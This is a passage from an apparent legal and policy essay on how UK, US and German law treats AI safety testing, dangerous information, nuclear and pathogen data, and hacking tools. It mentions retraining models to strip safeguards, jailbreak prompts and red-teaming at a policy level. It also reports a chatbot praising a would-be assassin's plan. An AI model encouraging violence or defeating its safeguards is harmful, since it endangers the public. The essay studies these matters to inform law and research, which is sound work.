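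Hall would also apply section 58 to some models. The Lords said in *R v G* that the section could cover an electronic key that gives access to useful information. Hall reasons that a model specially adapted to provide attack plans is similar, even though someone has to prompt it first. A general-purpose model isn't covered merely because people can misuse it. He also regards removing a model's safeguards as too remote from terrorism to justify liability, unless someone does it specifically to obtain terrorist content.

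On this reading, a researcher who retrains an open model on terrorist manuals to see how easily its safeguards fail possesses forbidden information in the form of the model. The academic excuse should protect her while she studies it. If she releases the model with her paper, she may be charged under the Serious Crime Act 2007 with assisting a section 58 offence. A person can be guilty of this if she believes that someone will commit the offence and that her act will help. Hall thinks this belief would be hard to prove unless the model had been specially adapted, as hers has been. The Act provides a defence of acting reasonably, though Hall says it is hard to predict how courts would apply it to AI.

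### Hall's proposals for extremist chatbots

Hall had done some informal red-teaming himself. LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024) reports that he posed as a member of the public on character.ai, a website that hosts chatbots with different personalities, and talked to several of them. He then called for new laws, writing that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and that it was hard to find a person legally responsible for what a chatbot said.

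His 2025 report was more cautious. He concluded that existing law deals adequately with attack instructions, but that it rarely applies when a chatbot encourages someone to commit terrorism. His main example was Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. Chail had told a chatbot about this purpose, and the chatbot called it "very wise". If a chatbot encourages a user in a private conversation, nobody commits the offence of encouraging terrorism, because the chatbot isn't a person and no human has published anything to another. Prosecutors could rarely charge whoever trained the chatbot either.

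Hall considered an offence modelled on the law against hacking tools. It would punish people who make, supply or possess a chatbot intending it to encourage terrorism. He thought this too broad. It could apply to someone experimenting with a chatbot for satire, or to the developer of a general model, who may be virtually certain that one of its millions of users will misuse it. In law, such certainty can count as intent. An offence limited to chatbots specially designed to produce terrorist content would be fairer, but most extremist propaganda falls outside the narrow legal definition of such content, so it would be very hard to prove that a chatbot was designed to produce it.

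He preferred making it an offence to create a program specifically designed to stir up hatred based on race, religion or sexuality. This would cover most terrorist propaganda without treating everyone involved as a terrorist. But he knew of no chatbot built to radicalise people into terrorism and saw little evidence that new laws were needed yet. He also listed "scaring off researchers and investors" among the ways a new law could fail.

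According to *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026), the government agreed to consider whether legislation on hatred should cover people who create and distribute specially trained terrorist chatbots. This commits ministers only to considering a law. Hall left his post as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation in November 2026, and Rupert Jones replaced him. In *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website*, the reviewer invites evidence for a government-commissioned review of the offence of encouraging terrorism, which may raise the same question.

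Hall's preferred offence would not cover most red-teamers, because they test chatbots that other people built for other purposes. But it could apply to a researcher who trains a hateful chatbot to find out whether detection software recognises its messages. She would need a defence like the "reasonable excuse" in section 58. Hall mentioned this possibility when he discussed terrorist chatbots, but left the drafting open.

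### The American rule on weapons instructions

American federal law on explosives does not criminalize possessing instructions. Section 842(p) of Title 18 covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), these acts are crimes only if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. *Title 18, §842*, a 2026 summary of the code, gives the same rule.

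The bill took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concerns about the First Amendment. A Justice Department report eventually helped the bill's supporters, according to the same study. The department had found that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available, including on the internet. Their availability was a good argument for acting, but also a reason not to ban possession, since many people who had them were presumably just curious.

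Section 842(p) covers fewer subjects than section 58, which can apply to any practical information for terrorists, such as advice on avoiding surveillance. A court might extend section 842(p) to instructions on obtaining ingredients or escaping afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's abridged report. Prosecutors could probably also bring conspiracy or aiding and abetting charges against someone who knowingly gave such help.

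The table applies both sections to a university study that tests whether a chatbot will write bomb-making instructions. Like the earlier analysis, it is an interpretation of the laws, not a summary of court decisions.

| What the researcher does | Section 58 (UK) | Section 842(p) (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer on a website | Possible offence, but academic excuse available | No offence |
| Saves the answer | Offence without an excuse; academic excuse available | No offence |
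| Sends it to a reviewer | Reviewer also needs an excuse | Offence only with guilty purpose or knowledge |
| Retrains a model to write such answers | Probable offence without an excuse; academic excuse available | No offence unless she shares it with guilty purpose or knowledge |
| Publishes only the failure rate | No offence | No offence |

The American rule, section 842(p), has its own weakness. It would be hard to use against a company whose chatbot gave instructions to a user who had said he was planning a bombing. The chatbot can't have guilty knowledge in law, and the company's staff probably haven't read the conversation. For much the same reason, Hall found it hard to hold anyone responsible for a chatbot's encouragement.

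### Research and prevention

The American approach burdens research less. Section 842(p) does not make it an offence for a tester to keep a chatbot's answer in her files, so she needs no excuse under that section for having it. In Britain, police who find the same answer have reason to suspect her, and she has to explain why she kept it. Both countries still restrict this text far less than abuse images, because a university researcher can generate it, keep it and let a colleague check it, and probably stay within the law.

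It is harder to say which approach prevents more harm. A terrorist manual shows no victim, so the case for punishing possession rests mainly on the arguments about later crimes, leaks and proof. British police can arrest a man for having a bomb manual before they have evidence of a plan, while American police may have to wait for some sign of a plot, when it may be too late to stop it.

Section 58 adds less to British law than this comparison suggests. If prosecutors can prove that someone had a terrorist purpose, they can already charge him with preparing an attack or possessing an article for terrorism. Section 58 matters most when his purpose is innocent, unknown, or violent but not terrorist.

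Some people who possess terrorist manuals are very dangerous. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children in Southport in 2024, had an al-Qaeda training manual, and a court convicted him under section 58 even though his attack was not classed as terrorism. The police could have arrested him for that offence before the attack if they had known about the manual. According to Hall's figures for England and Wales, prosecutors brought terrorism-related cases against 86 people in 2024, and the main charge concerned terrorist manuals in eight of them. Nobody knows how many of those eight people would have gone on to hurt someone.

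Hall reported that the government had adapted section 58 for a bill on organised immigration crime, and warned that exceptional measures against terrorism may become normal in ordinary criminal law. Researchers who collect techniques for other kinds of misuse could then face the same problem, perhaps without the excuse for academic research.

Chatbots may make section 58 less effective against attackers. Hall suggested that people who can ask a chatbot for instructions will have less reason to keep a manual, so prosecutions under the section may decline. He also noted that safeguards, factual errors and fear of surveillance limited how useful chatbots were to terrorists. As models improve, they will probably make fewer errors, so public safety will depend more on whether the safeguards work. Testing those safeguards may then prevent more harm than prosecuting people who keep manuals.

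Parliament could help those testers without repealing section 58 by adding AI safety testing to the section's examples of a reasonable excuse. The police could still arrest someone on suspicion, and prosecutors could still show that a claim of safety testing was false. But testers at companies and charities would no longer have to guess whether a jury would accept an excuse that the Act doesn't mention.

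## Nuclear secrets and pathogen data

American law generally lets people keep bomb-making instructions but is much stricter about information on nuclear weapons. Such information can be a legal secret from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never worked for the government. With dangerous germs, the law controls who may hold them but leaves most of the data about them open to everyone, including people who train AI models. Some biologists have proposed a change that would bring the rules for a small part of biology closer to those for nuclear weapons.

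### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act calls nuclear secrets Restricted Data. The term covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Most other government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them, but anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret automatically, or "born secret". As Mark and Scher explain, the data doesn't have to come from the government, so the Act can apply to research by a company or a university.

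The definition, read literally, covers much ordinary reactor engineering. Congress loosened the system in 1954 to help a civilian nuclear industry develop, and the Department of Energy keeps a running list of what it has declassified. Physicists could have worked out much of the declassified information for themselves.

Congress passed the first version of the Act in 1946, but scientists had already begun keeping nuclear secrets on their own. Before the United States entered the Second World War, a group reportedly led by the physicist Leo Szilard held back papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. One withheld paper reported that a particular material would work well in reactors. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to another material, which they could never get enough of. This is about the strongest case there is for scientific secrecy. The secrecy worked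 because the Germans had no published result to check theirs against, and a safety researcher who makes a mistake today is in the same position if nobody else may publish on the subject.

As Mark and Scher describe it, the Act's criminal provision on communicating Restricted Data applies to people who mean to injure the United States or help a foreign country, so it doesn't punish possession alone, as the offences for abuse images do. Other laws do punish retaining secret material without authorisation. Jack Teixeira, who leaked military documents in Discord chat rooms, pleaded guilty to wilfully retaining national defence information as well as transmitting it. His documents weren't Restricted Data. Prosecutions over Restricted Data are very rare, partly because a public trial could confirm the secret or reveal more. Even Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008 for passing Israel about 150 documents,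 some on nuclear weapons, faced espionage charges instead.

A university researcher might ask a chatbot for nuclear weapon designs to test its safeguards. The definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who or what produced the information, so a correct answer could be classified as soon as it appears on her screen. Courts have rarely considered whether information can be "born secret" in this way, so she would have little to guide her.

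She would also struggle to mark the answers, because only people who know the secrets can reliably tell a working weapon design from a plausible mistake, whereas anyone can see what a picture shows. If she asked an official whether an answer was right, an honest reply would give away part of the secret. She could count how often the chatbot complied and publish that figure, but she couldn't establish how often it gave dangerous information. In this respect nuclear secrecy blocks a finding more completely than a possession offence does, because even breaking the law wouldn't get her the evidence.

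### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. Under the born-secret rule, it did not matter whether the magazine had obtained the information from a leak or worked it out itself.

The judge granted an order against publication, which was a clear prior restraint. He reasoned that free speech could not extend to information destructive enough to end everyone's right to life, and with it the right to speak. Then another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter covering the same material. The government dropped its case, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. According to Mark and Scher, this is still the only case in which a court has directly addressed born secrets, and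 the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The order failed because it bound only the magazine. By 1979, too many other people knew the information or could work it out. By going to court, the government also gave people a reason to read the article.

Nuclear secrecy may still have helped keep weapons from non-state groups. Mark and Scher point out that there have been no widely publicised reports of such a group possessing a nuclear weapon. But they also say that the foundations of nuclear physics were public before the bomb existed, and that building a weapon takes materials that the public can't easily get. Secrecy and control of materials have operated together since the 1940s, so nobody can say how much secrecy contributed.

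### Could the government classify AI research?

Mark and Scher examine the Atomic Energy Act because some people want a similar law for AI research, to keep dangerous methods from criminals and rival states. They think enforcing such a law would be a classic prior restraint. Their view carries some weight because they favour restricting dangerous AI and would presumably have preferred a different answer.

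They argue that Congress would first have to pass a new law, because no federal agency has the power to classify private AI research. Labelling a paper as secret wouldn't restrain its author until the government acted on the label, for example by asking a judge to stop publication. The government would then have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the *New York Times* won the right to publish classified research on defence. A general appeal to national security wouldn't be enough, and the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people.

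In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs cause. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that courts had set no clear precedent for restraining speech because of speculative risks, however large. They think courts would uphold a restraint on AI research only with hard evidence.

Most AI papers would probably fail the test on the word "direct" alone. A paper about a better training method does no damage until someone pays to build a model with it and someone else misuses that model. Exact instructions for defeating the safeguards on a model that can already help make weapons would come closer to meeting the test. A safety study that reports only how often those safeguards fail would be far from meeting it, though the study might well embarrass officials.

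A court would want hard evidence of a model's dangers, and that evidence has to come from testing. If the government classified the tests, a judge might still see them in private, but the public couldn't assess whether the secrecy was justified, and independent testers couldn't challenge the government's account.

AI research would be harder to keep secret than nuclear research because people can do some of it on personal computers and share it in seconds. The government would therefore face the problem it had with the *Press Connection* far more often.

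Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing AI models has better legal prospects. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the rules give clear standards, the agency decides promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Licensing would also restrict safety researchers less than classification would, because it would limit the release of models but still let people publish what they had learned about them.

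### A classifier for secrets the company couldn't see

AI companies have a marking problem too. Anthropic wanted to know whether its chatbot Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon, but its staff couldn't judge the answers against classified information. Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, could do so, and they began red-teaming Claude in a top secret computing environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading AI model had been used in such an environment.

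After a year of this testing, the two organisations began building a classifier to sort conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The company announced it on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Anthropic describes the work as follows:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that let it share the list with the company.
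2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. They used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

NNSA couldn't share its secrets, but its list, like a hash list, let Anthropic recognise dangerous material without holding it. Anthropic couldn't freely share its users' conversations, and the artificial prompts solved that problem. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

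In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic didn't spell out the share of worrying prompts, but if all the errors were missed worrying prompts, it was about 73% (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, that leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts. Wrongly flagging none of 80 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3.7%, by the same arithmetic that applies to a run of clean results from an image model.

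That could matter a great deal in ordinary use, where nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is a student, a journalist or a worried citizen. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is worrying, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 worrying ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

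Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but red-teamers write deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would presumably avoid.

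### Who could check it

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic could easily check the whole system alone. NNSA knows which questions lead towards real secrets but apparently doesn't see ordinary users' conversations, while Anthropic sees the conversations but doesn't know the secrets. A question that looks harmless to Anthropic and appears in none of NNSA's examples could therefore go undetected.

Outsiders can check much less. A university researcher could write her own prompts, but the classifier monitors conversations for the company, and she may never find out whether it flagged hers. She also lacks NNSA's list. If she had it, she could measure how well the classifier follows the list, but not whether the list itself is good. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA, but this is not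 an independent check of Anthropic's classifier.

Anthropic's announcement gives the classifier's accuracy but omits the rate at which Claude disclosed dangerous information during a year of government testing. That rate matters more than any figure Anthropic published. NNSA may have good reason to conceal which answers were correct, but a single overall rate seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, although a very high rate might encourage people to try.

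Government auditors or a separate national laboratory, with security clearance and no ties to either partner, could repeat the test on new prompts and publish only the error rates. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but the auditor would have less reason to want a good result.

The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and the government, which collapsed within months. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026) reports that agencies had six months to comply. NNSA is part of one of those agencies, and it can't test Claude without using it. If the order is read literally, a contract dispute about other subjects was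 enough to end the only outside testing that could compare Claude's answers with the secrets, and a university couldn't have taken over that testing.

### Germs and their data

Laboratories in the United States must register with the federal government before they hold any of the germs and toxins on its list of the most dangerous ones, and the government vets the people who will have access. But registration applies to physical material, and anyone may generally download the published genetic sequence of a virus, study it, and train an AI model on it.

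Until recently, this division was reasonable. Sequence data help people design vaccines and diagnostic tests, and turning a sequence into a dangerous germ takes a laboratory and considerable skill. AI could make that step easier. Biologists now train models on huge amounts of genetic data, much as other developers train chatbots on text, and some of them fear that such a model could eventually help design a more dangerous virus.

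There is some evidence that a model's abilities with viruses depend on its training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain viral data out of training. Both performed worse on tasks involving viruses. Some members of the team then retrained Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded, and it improved.

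The biologists studied whether removing dangerous training data still protects a model after someone retrains it. They used real data, and another team could repeat their work. Cretu and colleagues had to use stand-ins to study the same question for abuse images.

For now, developers decide for themselves what to leave out. Jassi Pannu, the senior researcher behind the proposal for new controls, wrote that developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky and so make "their best guess" (Euronews, 2026). Bloomfield and colleagues note that the main federal safety rules for biological research bind only institutions that take government grants, which leaves much private research to voluntary promises.

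### Five levels of access

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data would help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions.

| Level | Condition for access | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access | Logs of who used the data, limits on download rates |
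| 2 | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| 3 | Approval for the intended use | Secure environment, real-time risk scoring |
| 4 | Screening in advance | Secure environment, facial recognition |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY in England lets approved users analyse patient records without taking copies, and an American system did the same for Covid-19 records. But neither was built for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power.

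The rules would cover only newly created data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that removing data that are already public probably wouldn't work and could harm research and public health systems that depend on them. She adds that most of the data needed to train future biological models don't exist yet.

This is sensible, but it also means the Evo 2 experiment supports the proposal less than it first appears to. If researchers can already get enough viral data to retrain a model, rules for new data won't stop anyone else from doing the same. The proposal would help most if the dangerous abilities require detailed laboratory data that nobody has collected yet. Bloomfield and colleagues assume such data are especially important, but they acknowledge that some models make useful predictions from sequences alone. They say the levels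 will need revising if models can learn enough from ordinary sequences.

The researchers also told Lawfare that it would be difficult to classify data by the abilities they might give a model instead of by the germ they describe. Scientists can easily follow a list of germs, but they may not know what a future model could learn from their measurements. The team therefore wants an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into precise rules, which scientists would apply before collecting data.

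The proposal has considerable support, though perhaps less than some reports suggest. Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say that these researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, which is broader and easier to support than five particular levels. The White House's Genesis Mission, meanwhile, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that the most competitive AI models use all the data they can get, so a developer that excludes large amounts tends to fall behind.

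### The problem of the next outbreak

Public health researchers need data most urgently at the start of an outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak.

A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), tests this exception against the events of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, before most governments had begun to respond. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were producing detailed data that might have belonged at level 3 or 4. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions in January,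 when nobody knew how serious the disease was and the panel might not have met.

This looks more serious than the implementation problem described in the post, which supports the proposal. In the workshop paper, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for a "significant and ongoing" outbreak, but in early January 2020 few people could have shown that the COVID-19 outbreak was significant. A better rule might keep data on any newly discovered human disease open for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the board found a specific reason to restrict them. A dangerous dataset might then go unrestricted, but scientists could work on a pandemic before officials recognised it as one.

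### Repeating research on restricted data

Graded access would also make research harder to repeat. Today a scientist who doubts a published result can often download the data and check it. At level 3 she would need approval for that use, and at level 4 she would have to pass screening first. If the original team had taken months to get access, an unpaid reviewer might not apply.

Once inside, however, she might find checking easier than it usually is in open science, because both teams would use the same data in the same environment. Some of these systems also keep a public log of every analysis.

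Testing a model for safety would be harder than checking an ordinary biological result. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from taking the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data out of the research environment, so outsiders couldn't test those models on their own computers. The environment's operators could allow only statistics or harmless summaries to leave. A tester could publish how often a model produced something dangerous, but readers would also need access to the environment to see the evidence.

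One suggested security measure might damage the research. Bloomfield and colleagues propose planting realistic fake data so that its use would reveal a possible theft. They warn that honest researchers must not use the fake data by accident. A team that did so could publish a false result, and a second team using the same dataset might confirm it.

Genetic privacy protections in the United States show how access decisions can go wrong. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, uses committees of its own staff to decide who may see certain genetic data. The committees can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or meant to block unpopular research. Appeals are difficult or impossible.

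Bloomfield and colleagues propose to avoid this with clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. These protections are much better than those in the British scheme for authorised AI testers. They also resemble the safeguards that American courts require when a government licenses speech. The proposal may need them, because a private laboratory that produced level 4 data could publish its conclusions but couldn't post the data online, and a court might well call that a prior restraint.

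The NIH could avoid some of this legal risk by making the controls a condition of its grants, which the team suggests as a temporary measure if Congress doesn't act. However, the rules would then not cover private companies. The team wants them to cover every scientist, which would make the rules more effective but probably also more open to a constitutional challenge. Congress could also pay for a shared secure environment so that small laboratories could afford to comply. Without that money, only rich institutions might be able to do research on the most sensitive data, even if the board never refused anyone.

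### Export rules

American export rules restrict technology that leaves the country, and they can affect research without making anything permanently secret. Mark and Scher contrast them with the Atomic Energy Act, which applies even to academic researchers. But export rules have sometimes restricted academics too. In the 1990s the government's list of military goods included encryption software, and a researcher named Bernstein challenged the licence requirement. He argued that it kept him from freely teaching his encryption method, presenting it at conferences or publishing it in journals. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his software was a form of speech.

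The Bernstein decision doesn't bind other courts, and judges have been less sympathetic to people who supply working software. In 2008 a court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions, although he, like Bernstein, argued that code is speech. Mark and Scher think Bernstein won because he used his code to communicate with other researchers. By this reasoning, a safety researcher has more protection when she publishes a method for others to read than when she privately sends a foreign colleague a program to run. This is an odd result for anyone worried about misuse, since the colleague may be trustworthy and anyone can read the publication.

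Export rules can also cut off access to the models that researchers want to test. In June 2026 the U.S. government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, the company said it would disable both for all customers, so Americans lost access as well. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had given permission to reactivate them. In the meantime, a customer who had already tested either model could still publish the results, but other customers couldn't repeat the test.

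## Hacking tools, digital locks and access to closed models

Computer security researchers have worked under laws like these for longer than AI testers have. A consultant checking an office for weak passwords runs the same password-guessing program a thief would use. Several countries restrict such programs, so security researchers' experience gives some evidence of what happens when the law treats research tools as criminal ones.

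### Germany's ban on hacking tools

The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime committed its members to punishing people who make or obtain programs for breaking into computers, but said this should not criminalise authorised testing. Germany put the ban into section 202c of its Criminal Code in August 2007 but left out the provision on testing. The section punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was one year in prison and is now two. The section doesn't mention possession, but almost anyone who has such a program has made or obtained it.

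The wording worried researchers because a program has no purpose apart from what people do with it. Before any court had ruled, Stefan Esser, who studied flaws in the web language PHP, withdrew demonstration code he had published, and the developers of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, moved the project out of Germany. The magazine *TecChannel* tried to test the law by reporting the government's information security office to prosecutors, because the office's website directed readers to a password-guessing program. The prosecutors declined to act.

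The Federal Constitutional Court gave a fuller answer on 18 May 2009, in a decision on complaints from the head of a security company, a university lecturer and a Linux user. The judges read the section narrowly, as covering a program only if someone developed or modified it in order to commit these offences. That intention has to be visible from the outside, for example in how the program works or how its maker advertises it. A program isn't covered just because criminals find it useful. The judges also said that a tester who obtains real malware to try out a client's defences, with the client's permission, has a forbidden program but lacks the necessary intent because she isn't preparing a crime.

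The court then dismissed the complaints as inadmissible because, on this reading, the section did not threaten the complainants, though the reading itself gave them most of what they wanted.

The British ban on image generators resembles this ruling in one respect, because it doesn't cover general-purpose models. But a British researcher who obtains an offender's generator to study it would have to prove a defence, whereas a German tester who obtains malware for a client commits no offence in the first place.

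There is no well-known case of a German researcher being prosecuted merely for obtaining a tool. The main effect of section 202c in its first two years therefore seems to have been to make researchers cautious, though nobody can count the projects they quietly dropped. The 2009 decision suggests that much of their fear was exaggerated, but they could not have known this in 2007, and a later ruling doesn't bring back a project that has already moved abroad.

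Germany's offence of unauthorised access has done more direct damage. In 2021 a freelance programmer found that Modern Solution, which supplied software to online shops, had left the data of about 700,000 shoppers badly protected. Police searched his home after the flaw became public. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000 for accessing the database, the step that had established the flaw, although his tools were lawful. A higher court in Aachen upheld the conviction that November.

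The German justice ministry proposed a remedy the same month. Its draft law would have protected people who access a system to find a flaw and report it to somebody who can fix it. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and parliament did not pass the draft before the February 2025 election.

### Promises to security researchers

The American equivalent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Security researchers often test systems without the owners' permission, so for decades they depended on prosecutors' discretion. In May 2022 the Justice Department issued a charging policy that says prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as using a computer only to look for, examine or fix a "security flaw" in good faith. The researcher must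 also avoid harming people and use what she learns mainly to improve security or safety.

The policy removes the worst risk for most honest researchers but, like the comfort letter proposed for image testers, it can't bind a later administration or stop private lawsuits. The bigger difficulty for AI testers is what counts as a "security flaw". A chatbot that leaks another user's messages clearly has one, but it is much less clear whether the term covers a chatbot that gives worse advice to women or an image generator that makes strangers in photos appear nude on request.

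Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would create one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards. Researchers cannot use his announcement as a defence in court, because only Parliament can amend the Act. Even once enacted, a defence to unauthorised access would not protect someone whose test produces illegal images, which is an offence under a different statute.

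### The request for an AI exemption from the digital lock rules

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, also forbids people to break digital locks, the technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film or a program. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a practical guide to the law, explains that liability under section 1201 depends on whether someone broke a lock to reach a work, rather than on whether she copied or modified it, as in ordinary copyright law. Someone who breaks the lock may therefore be liable even if everything she does afterwards is lawful.

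This can amount to an indirect ban on publishing a finding. Matthew Green, a computer security professor, made a similar argument in court, saying that section 1201 restricted too much speech and that its exemption system worked like a licence to speak. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments in August 2024, but its ruling concerned the law as a whole, so a researcher can still argue that the section is unconstitutional as applied to her own work.

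Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions to Section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks, after a recommendation from the Copyright Office. Petitioners have to show that the ban is harming lawful uses of a class of works, or is likely to. Security researchers already have an exemption. In October 2023 the office sought comment on a petition for one covering research on bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). The request later grew to cover "trustworthiness" research more generally.

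The proposed exemption for AI research attracted unusually strong support. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote letters calling for legal protection for such research, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, favoured one modelled on the existing rule for security research. The transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) shows Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, appearing on behalf of academics who test AI systems. The opponents included AACS, the body behind the encryption on Blu-ray discs, which was presumably concerned mainly about the precedent.

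The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, had recommended the refusal on the grounds that the researchers' problems "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201 (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). She acknowledged that the research was important but thought an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). The office's general counsel said that the telecommunications agency tends to consider policy, while her office has to ask what the statute lets it do.

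As in Germany, the office's reason for refusing helped the people it refused. It said that three common practices do not break a digital lock in the sense of section 1201: writing prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how fast a user may send requests. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, concluded that a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit for doing only these things may have grounds to call the threat bogus. Geiger also coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked the office for this clarification, so he had some reason to present it as a success.

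He and Chopra nevertheless stressed its limits. Cohen was also cautious in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, although her company, HackerOne, had also lobbied for the change. The office interpreted the law but created no exemption. A court can disagree with its interpretation, and a company that can't sue under section 1201 may still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or for breach of its terms of service.

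The clarification also doesn't help a researcher who has to get past encryption. Suppose a company sells a device with an encrypted AI model stored on it, and two researchers decrypt the model in the same way. If one does so to find out whether an attacker could take over the device, the exemption for security research may protect her, provided she meets its conditions. The other wants to know whether the model treats black customers worse than white ones, and section 1201 probably forbids what he did. Geiger and Chopra list discrimination, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate imagery among the flaws that existing protections for security research may not cover, and AI safety researchers spend much of their time on such flaws.

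This gap probably blocks few findings for now. People mostly test closed models by typing requests into them, as any customer does, and those who need a model's weights can use an open one. The gap would matter more if companies began putting powerful models on phones and other devices in encrypted form.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun another round of exemptions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Petitions for new exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the office announced that it had sorted them into ten classes. The notice sets out all ten for comment, but the office's summary of it names only one, on repairing computer programs, so the summary doesn't show whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. Supporters of each class have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February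 2027. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so security researchers should keep theirs. New exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. If nobody petitioned for an AI research exemption in time, the next chance is three years away.

### What a company's terms forbid

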